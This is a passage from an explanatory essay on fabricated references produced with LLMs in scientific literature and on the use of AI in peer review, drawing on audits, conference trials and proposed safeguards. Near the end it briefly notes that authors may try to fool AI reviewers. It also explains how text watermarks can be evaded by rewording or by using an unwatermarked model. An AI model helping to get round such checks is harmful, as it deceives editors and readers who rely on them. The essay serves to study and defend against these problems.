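The largest count is by Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in a 10 per cent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Software searched two large databases for each title and found 95.1 per cent of them. An LLM then removed entries that were not academic works, such as web pages, and the team searched Google Scholar for the rest.

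Such a search misses some real works because a database lacks them or the software misreads the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of unmatched references before LLMs came into wide use, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later excess over that baseline as fabricated. They did not judge individual references. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv and 1.91 per cent, or about one in 52, on SSRN. If the trends held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

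The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may explain the delay. If so, giving models access to the web did not solve the problem, and may have encouraged more people to let AI choose their references.

Rates of fabricated references were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Across arXiv subfields, fabricated references were more common where there were more signs of LLM writing, but the correlation of 0.44 means that LLM use accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Authors working alone or in small teams had higher rates than large teams, and newcomers also had higher rates. On arXiv, senior authors on affected papers had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. Their output then grew faster, and had largely caught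 up by 2025.

Most of the growth came from papers with a few fabricated references among many real ones, which suggests hurried authors more than entirely fake papers. SSRN is a partial exception, because the share of its papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by two percentage points. Moderators and journals stopped few of the fabricated references. The team estimated that 78.8 per cent of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and that 85.3 per cent of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

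The baseline method can overcount LLM fabrications because it attributes to LLMs anything else that raised the unmatched share after 2022, such as busier paper mills. It also undercounts them, because the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it consistently, which excludes the fabrications that have spread furthest.

Topaz's near-miss led him to audit the biomedical literature, and *The Lancet* published the results in May 2026. His team's software scanned about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold:

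| Period | Affected papers | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

News reports often give a different figure, a rise from 4 to 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. A single paper can contain several.

The audit gives better evidence that fabricated references are increasing than of how common they are. About 91 per cent of the references its software flagged as fabricated really were, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not estimate how many it missed. The team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23 per cent of them. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect one only if the reference carried a wrong identifier. With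 about 39 checked references per paper, Topaz's rate for late 2025 comes to 1.3 fabricated references per 10,000, while Zhao's rate for the same archive a few months earlier was 27 per 10,000, about twenty times higher. The identifier requirement probably explains much of that difference. The audit also could not determine why references were fabricated, and Topaz's team lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes.

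Naddaf and Quill report a third estimate, between the other two. *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI ran more than 4,000 publications from 2025 through a checking tool, and the journalists examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one untraceable reference in 65 of them, or about 160 per 10,000 publications screened. Another 22 of the 100 cited real works, which shows that such tools are far from reliable unless a person checks their results.

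The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, used software to compare the references in its submissions with databases and the web (ICLR, 2026). The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication. They told *Nature* that about 1,000 manuscripts had flagged references but would not say how many of these they rejected. The number is at most 779, because that is how many of the 19,525 submissions (4 per cent) they rejected for violations of any kind, without a decision on merit.

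Esau, Shmatko and colleagues reported a much higher figure in an earlier scan, *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, which found problems in 50 of 300 papers. GPTZero sells the checking software, and many of its examples are real papers listed with the wrong authors, which Zhao's method would count as genuine. But three to five reviewers had read each paper, and most had missed the errors. At ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, the organisers found citations to non-existent works in over 100 papers they had accepted.

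### How much harm they do

A fabricated reference is one of the easiest errors to expose. Checking 39 references at a minute each would add about 40 minutes to a four-hour review, and software can do most of the checking. Brandolini's law hardly applies here, provided that somebody checks. Even in early 2026, Topaz's audit found fabricated references in only one of every 277 papers. Reference errors were also common before generative AI. Systematic reviews cited by his team found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals.

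A persistent reader can still find a source despite a misspelt name, however, while a fabricated reference has no source to find. It also shows that the author can't have read the work as cited. How much doubt this casts on the rest of the paper depends on the case. Guillaume Cabanac, who tracks undeclared AI text, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints as a *Nature* article. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that an LLM had suggested the reference and that it did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it. In another paper in Topaz's audit, on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, so it would be hard to trust anything in it without checking.

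Medicine has more at stake because its trials feed into systematic reviews, which feed into the guidelines doctors follow. Topaz said in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that other papers already cite some of the fabricated works and that some appear in systematic reviews. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

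The best-known case outside the journals is a US government report on chronic disease in children, published in May 2025 by the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that some of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the references the same day, according to Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the retraction tracker Retraction Watch, said in Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations a Red Flag for Experts* that the errors resembled those in known AI cases but nobody could be certain.

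West's only apparent comment on the affair is a Bluesky post. He shared a NOTUS health story, probably the one about the affair, with an ironic welcome to the "golden age of science that is transparent, rigorous, and trustworthy".

Replacing the references did not fix another error in the report, which cited a real review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's authors, said in Fortune (2025) that it compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo, and did not cover therapy. Somebody had to read the review to catch this error, because a database search would have confirmed only that the review exists.

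## Should AI review papers, and what safeguards does West favour?

Journals rely on peer reviewers to do that kind of reading, and many reviewers now get help from an LLM. West's published views on this practice consist of one sentence in a joint reply with Bender and Bergstrom and a short passage in an online lesson with Bergstrom.

In a 2023 preprint by Binz and colleagues, West and two coauthors wrote that producing peer reviews with LLMs is "tantamount to abrogating our responsibility" to evaluate other scientists' methods, reasoning and conclusions in depth. They counted this among the uses that existing norms already forbid. In *The AI Scientist*, Bergstrom and West accuse some researchers of "shirking their peer review duties" by letting LLMs write all or part of their reviews. They also complain that an elite journal published a guide to doing so.

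They probably mean a careers column in *Nature* by Dritjon Gruda, who studies organisational behaviour at the Catholic University of Portugal. According to Mind Matters (2025), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, Gruda thought an LLM could help rephrase a reviewer's notes as long as it did not write the full review. Bergstrom, speaking for himself, objected that having an LLM synthesise superficial notes "falls far, far short of writing an adequate peer review". Gruda and Bergstrom disagree less than it seems, since a reviewer with detailed notes has already evaluated the paper.

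West's objection is about responsibility, so better AI reviews would not answer it. A reviewer who submits a machine-written report without studying the manuscript has not evaluated it, even if the report is excellent. The objection is weaker when a journal openly adds an AI review to the human ones, because nobody is passing off AI output as their own judgement. Whether journals should do that depends on how good the AI reviews are.

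### What authors get from an AI review

More than half of researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI tools while reviewing, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, ran 10,389 of its reviews from 2021 onwards through Pangram, an AI-text detector. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 more than 30 per cent of reviews contained some AI writing.

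The editors then compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI writing discussed theory more and data less, and they scored much worse on a standard readability formula. The editors treat the low scores as a sign of poor quality, but the formula uses only syllable counts and sentence lengths, so it doesn't measure whether the criticisms were right. The reduced attention to data is more worrying, though that finding also comes from counting words such as "sample" and "mechanism".

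King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared the content of reviews and came to a very different conclusion. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. Authors rated these reviews highly. For each manuscript, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review using the experts' instructions and another using a tailored prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

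The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, both overall and on each aspect that King and Worthington considered, such as methods and sources. The AI reviews contained no fabricated references and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Because an AI judge might prefer AI prose, three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each without knowing which review was which. They too preferred the AI review in most cases (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Thirty human judgements is a small sample, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's comments led to better papers. But their human reviewers were paid experts working under unusually good conditions, so it is hard to attribute the result to tired, unpaid reviewers.

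King and Worthington also describe two other comparisons from 2026, with opposite results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Two editors at a cardiology journal compared human reviews of 40 manuscripts with reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Without being told which were which, they scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measures, and an editor may well find a review more useful even though it raises fewer points.

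The largest trial was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Submissions had roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 29,000. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day. At four hours per review, people would have needed about 92,000 hours. So AI can greatly reduce the time needed for some of the checking as well as the writing, at least for faults that are visible in the text.

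Verma reports that people who answered a survey about the trial found the AI reviews useful. They preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions, but thought the AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues. About half of the committee members and chairs who responded said the AI reviews raised problems that human reviewers would have missed. Only about one in seven said an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper.

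In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) surveyed researchers who had received both AI and human reviews of their manuscripts. The respondents overwhelmingly preferred to use AI to check their own work before submission, and did not want it to replace human reviewers.

### Why useful comments don't guarantee a sound verdict

A review helps authors improve a paper and helps an editor decide whether to publish it. AI systems have done much worse at the second job. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. Verma had not told the models how selective to be, so an editor could correct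 for some of this leniency by demanding higher scores, but only if the models gave better papers higher scores.

An AI reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes an experiment in which Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim had four models judge 200 published papers. Adding one sentence about a manuscript's history raised the overall acceptance rate from 4 to 18 per cent, and one model's rate from 15.5 to 68.5 per cent. Torres also describes a test in which researchers planted 357 errors in real papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The shares that three leading models found differed by about 50 percentage points, so a journal's choice of model could matter a great deal. Authors may also try to mislead an AI reviewer. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy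 to fool*, treats vulnerability to such attempts as a general weakness of these tools.

Le Guellec and Kim concluded that anyone who asks authors for further experiments should be accountable for the request, which an LLM can't be. West's position is similar. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist, ran a randomised experiment that gave human reviewers AI assistance on about 20,000 reviews. He is more enthusiastic about AI and thinks it is good at spotting gaps, but he too thinks judgement calls still need people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026).

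Bergstrom has since modelled, without West, how unreliable verdicts can overload the peer review system. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) assume that authors know roughly how good their papers are. Submitting to an elite journal involves effort and delay, valued at *c*, and acceptance brings a reward *v*. Submitting is worthwhile when *v·a* is greater than *c*, where *a* is the chance of acceptance. Authors therefore submit if they have better than a one-in-five chance when *v* is five times *c*, or better than a one-in-ten chance when it is ten times *c*.

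Noisy reviewing gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance, which tempts more authors to submit them. Editors then have to overwork their best reviewers or invite less qualified ones, which makes reviews noisier and increases submissions again. More journals add to the strain, because authors can send a rejected paper elsewhere, where it needs new reviewers. In an extreme case with perfectly informed authors and unlimited journals, every paper worth submitting eventually gets published, and the rejections along the way only discourage other authors from submitting.

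The same model can support AI reviewing. Liu and Tan extended it and found tipping points at which review quality collapses once submitting becomes easy enough. AI writing tools bring that collapse closer by lowering *c*, and recruiting more reviewers can't reverse it. Liu and Tan argue that reviews have to get better at telling good papers from bad, and that this requires AI assistance.

Their argument needs evidence that AI makes verdicts more accurate, and King and Worthington's study doesn't provide it. The rapidPeer service tells its reviewers to focus on helping the author, not on whether the paper suits a particular journal. In the experiments where AI did give verdicts, they were lenient or unstable. On present evidence, journals have good reason to give authors and editors AI comments that are labelled as such, but someone who has read the paper should still make the decision.

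### Safeguards West supports

West does not appear to have set out a full programme for journals, but his teaching and posts show some of his preferences. His clearest rule is that his own students must disclose how they use generative AI. According to the UW Information School, he told his Town Hall audience that this helps students understand how the technology works and where it falls short. He also gives more written tests than he used to.

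If journal authors disclosed how they used AI, editors and readers would know which parts of a paper deserve extra checking. Marelli's group wanted authors to publish their prompts and the model's responses too. But disclosure depends on authors being honest. Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that authors must state how they used AI, but admitted that journals and conferences usually lack tools to detect it reliably. West can compare a student's essay with a written test, whereas an editor may know an author only through the manuscript. Gartenberg and colleagues also point out that even honest disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers.

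In their joint reply, West, Bender and Bergstrom hoped that rules against plagiarism and concern for reputation would restrain misuse. Concern for reputation may restrain authors, who put their names on their papers, but it is a much weaker restraint on reviewers because most journals don't reveal reviewers' names to authors or readers.

Bergstrom and West also want to teach people when not to use LLMs. In their lesson, they ask students which parts of research a machine could take over without losing anything of value. They quote an article by Bergstrom and J. Bak-Coleman, who accept AI for formatting bibliographies but warn that "under time pressure, the line inevitably creeps". Bergstrom and Gross disclose that they wrote their text themselves but used ChatGPT to help with coding, spot-check numerical results and find some of their references. These uses are sensible, but they already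 go well beyond formatting a bibliography.

Teaching can improve researchers' judgement, but it doesn't give overworked reviewers more time. Bergstrom and Gross note that some reviewers use LLMs even where journals or conferences forbid it, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to be the whole problem. Training also goes out of date quickly. Lamar Pierce, editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* that people who make policy on AI should be immersed in using it, because static policies will soon be out of date.

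When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, limited how many proposals one investigator could submit, West wrote on Bluesky that the agency was "already feeling the effects of LLMs". He did not say whether he approved of the limit. By Bergstrom and Gross's reasoning, a cap discourages weak proposals because each one uses up a place that a better one could have taken. Unlike a submission fee, a cap doesn't favour researchers at rich institutions.

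Journals have a volume problem. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI writing account for nearly all of the increase. Editors rejected 70 per cent of the most heavily AI-written manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44 per cent of those with little or no AI writing. They invited revisions of 3 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second. They probably did not recognise the AI text, which suggests that they were responding to weak research. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer made a significant difference, so the gap may exist mostly because authors whose papers would have struggled anyway used AI more.

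But a cap works better for a large funder than for a journal, because an author who reaches one journal's limit can go to another, and a paper mill can submit under many names. Rejecting more papers without review would help, and in Bergstrom and Gross's model it benefits authors, readers and reviewers when a single journal does it well. Journals that share reviewers do it too rarely, however, because each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests, while reviewer fatigue affects them all.

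The safeguard that best fits West's diagnosis is to change what institutions reward. He has criticised publishing incentives since before ChatGPT, and he warned of "research for grants rather than grants for research" in a post about a policy reported by Duke University's student newspaper. Gartenberg and fellow editors at *Organization Science* found some evidence that incentives matter. They identified business schools that had started publishing more in 24 prestigious journals after a ranking began counting papers in them in 2005, and compared them with schools that had similar earlier records but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools increased their submissions by about one more paper a year each than the others did, and all of the extra papers showed signs of AI writing. The editors acknowledge that their measure of incentives is indirect, but they based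 it on data from before ChatGPT.

Pierce wants universities to stop counting publications and judge researchers on their best few contributions. He admits that this takes much longer and is more subjective, and that many public universities use counts to guard against biased evaluations. Bergstrom and Gross suggest smaller changes, such as paying reviewers, sending fewer revised papers back to them, and passing existing reviews on to the next journal. They also consider reducing the rewards for publishing in top journals, but they are unsure whether science would benefit, and no university or journal could do it alone. West has not publicly adopted Bergstrom's proposals as a package.

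### Safeguards other people propose

Automatic reference checking is the easiest of these to justify. Torres describes PaperRaven, a tool by Aaron Clauset in which an LLM suggests papers for a bibliography. Ordinary software then looks up each paper's DOI in two large databases and rejects any it can't confirm. The tool records the reason for every decision, so a reader can retrace the search. A journal could check submissions the same way, with a person reviewing the failures, since older books and reports often have no DOI. However, the method only confirms that a reference exists, so it would have passed the real but misdescribed review in the MAHA report.

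The preprint server arXiv now bans authors for one year if their manuscripts contain unchecked AI output, such as fabricated references or leftover chatbot instructions, according to *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery*, a collection of readers' letters in Issues in Science and Technology. This is close to West's insistence that researchers take responsibility for everything a model produces, because it penalises a failure to check while still allowing careful use. It also avoids having to prove who wrote a passage. But how well the ban deters authors depends on moderators, who by Zhao's estimate had been missing most fabricated references.

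Other rules do require someone to establish who wrote the text. According to the letters, NIH will not consider applications with "sections substantially developed by AI". Enforcing this probably requires AI-text detectors, which have become much more accurate. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent 2025 test in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human-written samples and missed between 0.45 and 3.8 per cent of AI-written ones. Pangram's own figure is 99.84 per cent accuracy on human text, or about one false alarm in 625.

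Even at that rate, a conference the size of AAAI-26 that screened 22,977 entirely human-written reviews would falsely flag about 37 of them. Flags are also less reliable when AI writing is rare. If 100 of 10,000 reviews are AI-written and the detector catches nearly all of them, it will also flag about 16 human-written ones, so roughly one flag in seven will be false. If 3,000 are AI-written, fewer than one flag in 200 will be false. Gartenberg and colleagues used Pangram only to measure trends across thousands of texts, because they did not think any detector was fully reliable on a single text. Pangram also can't detect AI use that leaves no trace in the prose, such as using a model to choose the statistical analysis.

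Watermarking would build a signal into the text as the model writes it. In one design, the developer's software uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves and makes the model favour one half. A person who doesn't know the key would pick favoured words about 50 per cent of the time. If the model picks them 75 per cent of the time, a 200-word passage will contain about 150 instead of 100, a difference far too large to be chance. But rewording the text weakens the signal, and anyone can avoid it by running a freely downloadable model without a watermark. A watermark also doesn't show whether a reviewer studied the paper and had an LLM tidy up detailed notes or never opened the manuscript.
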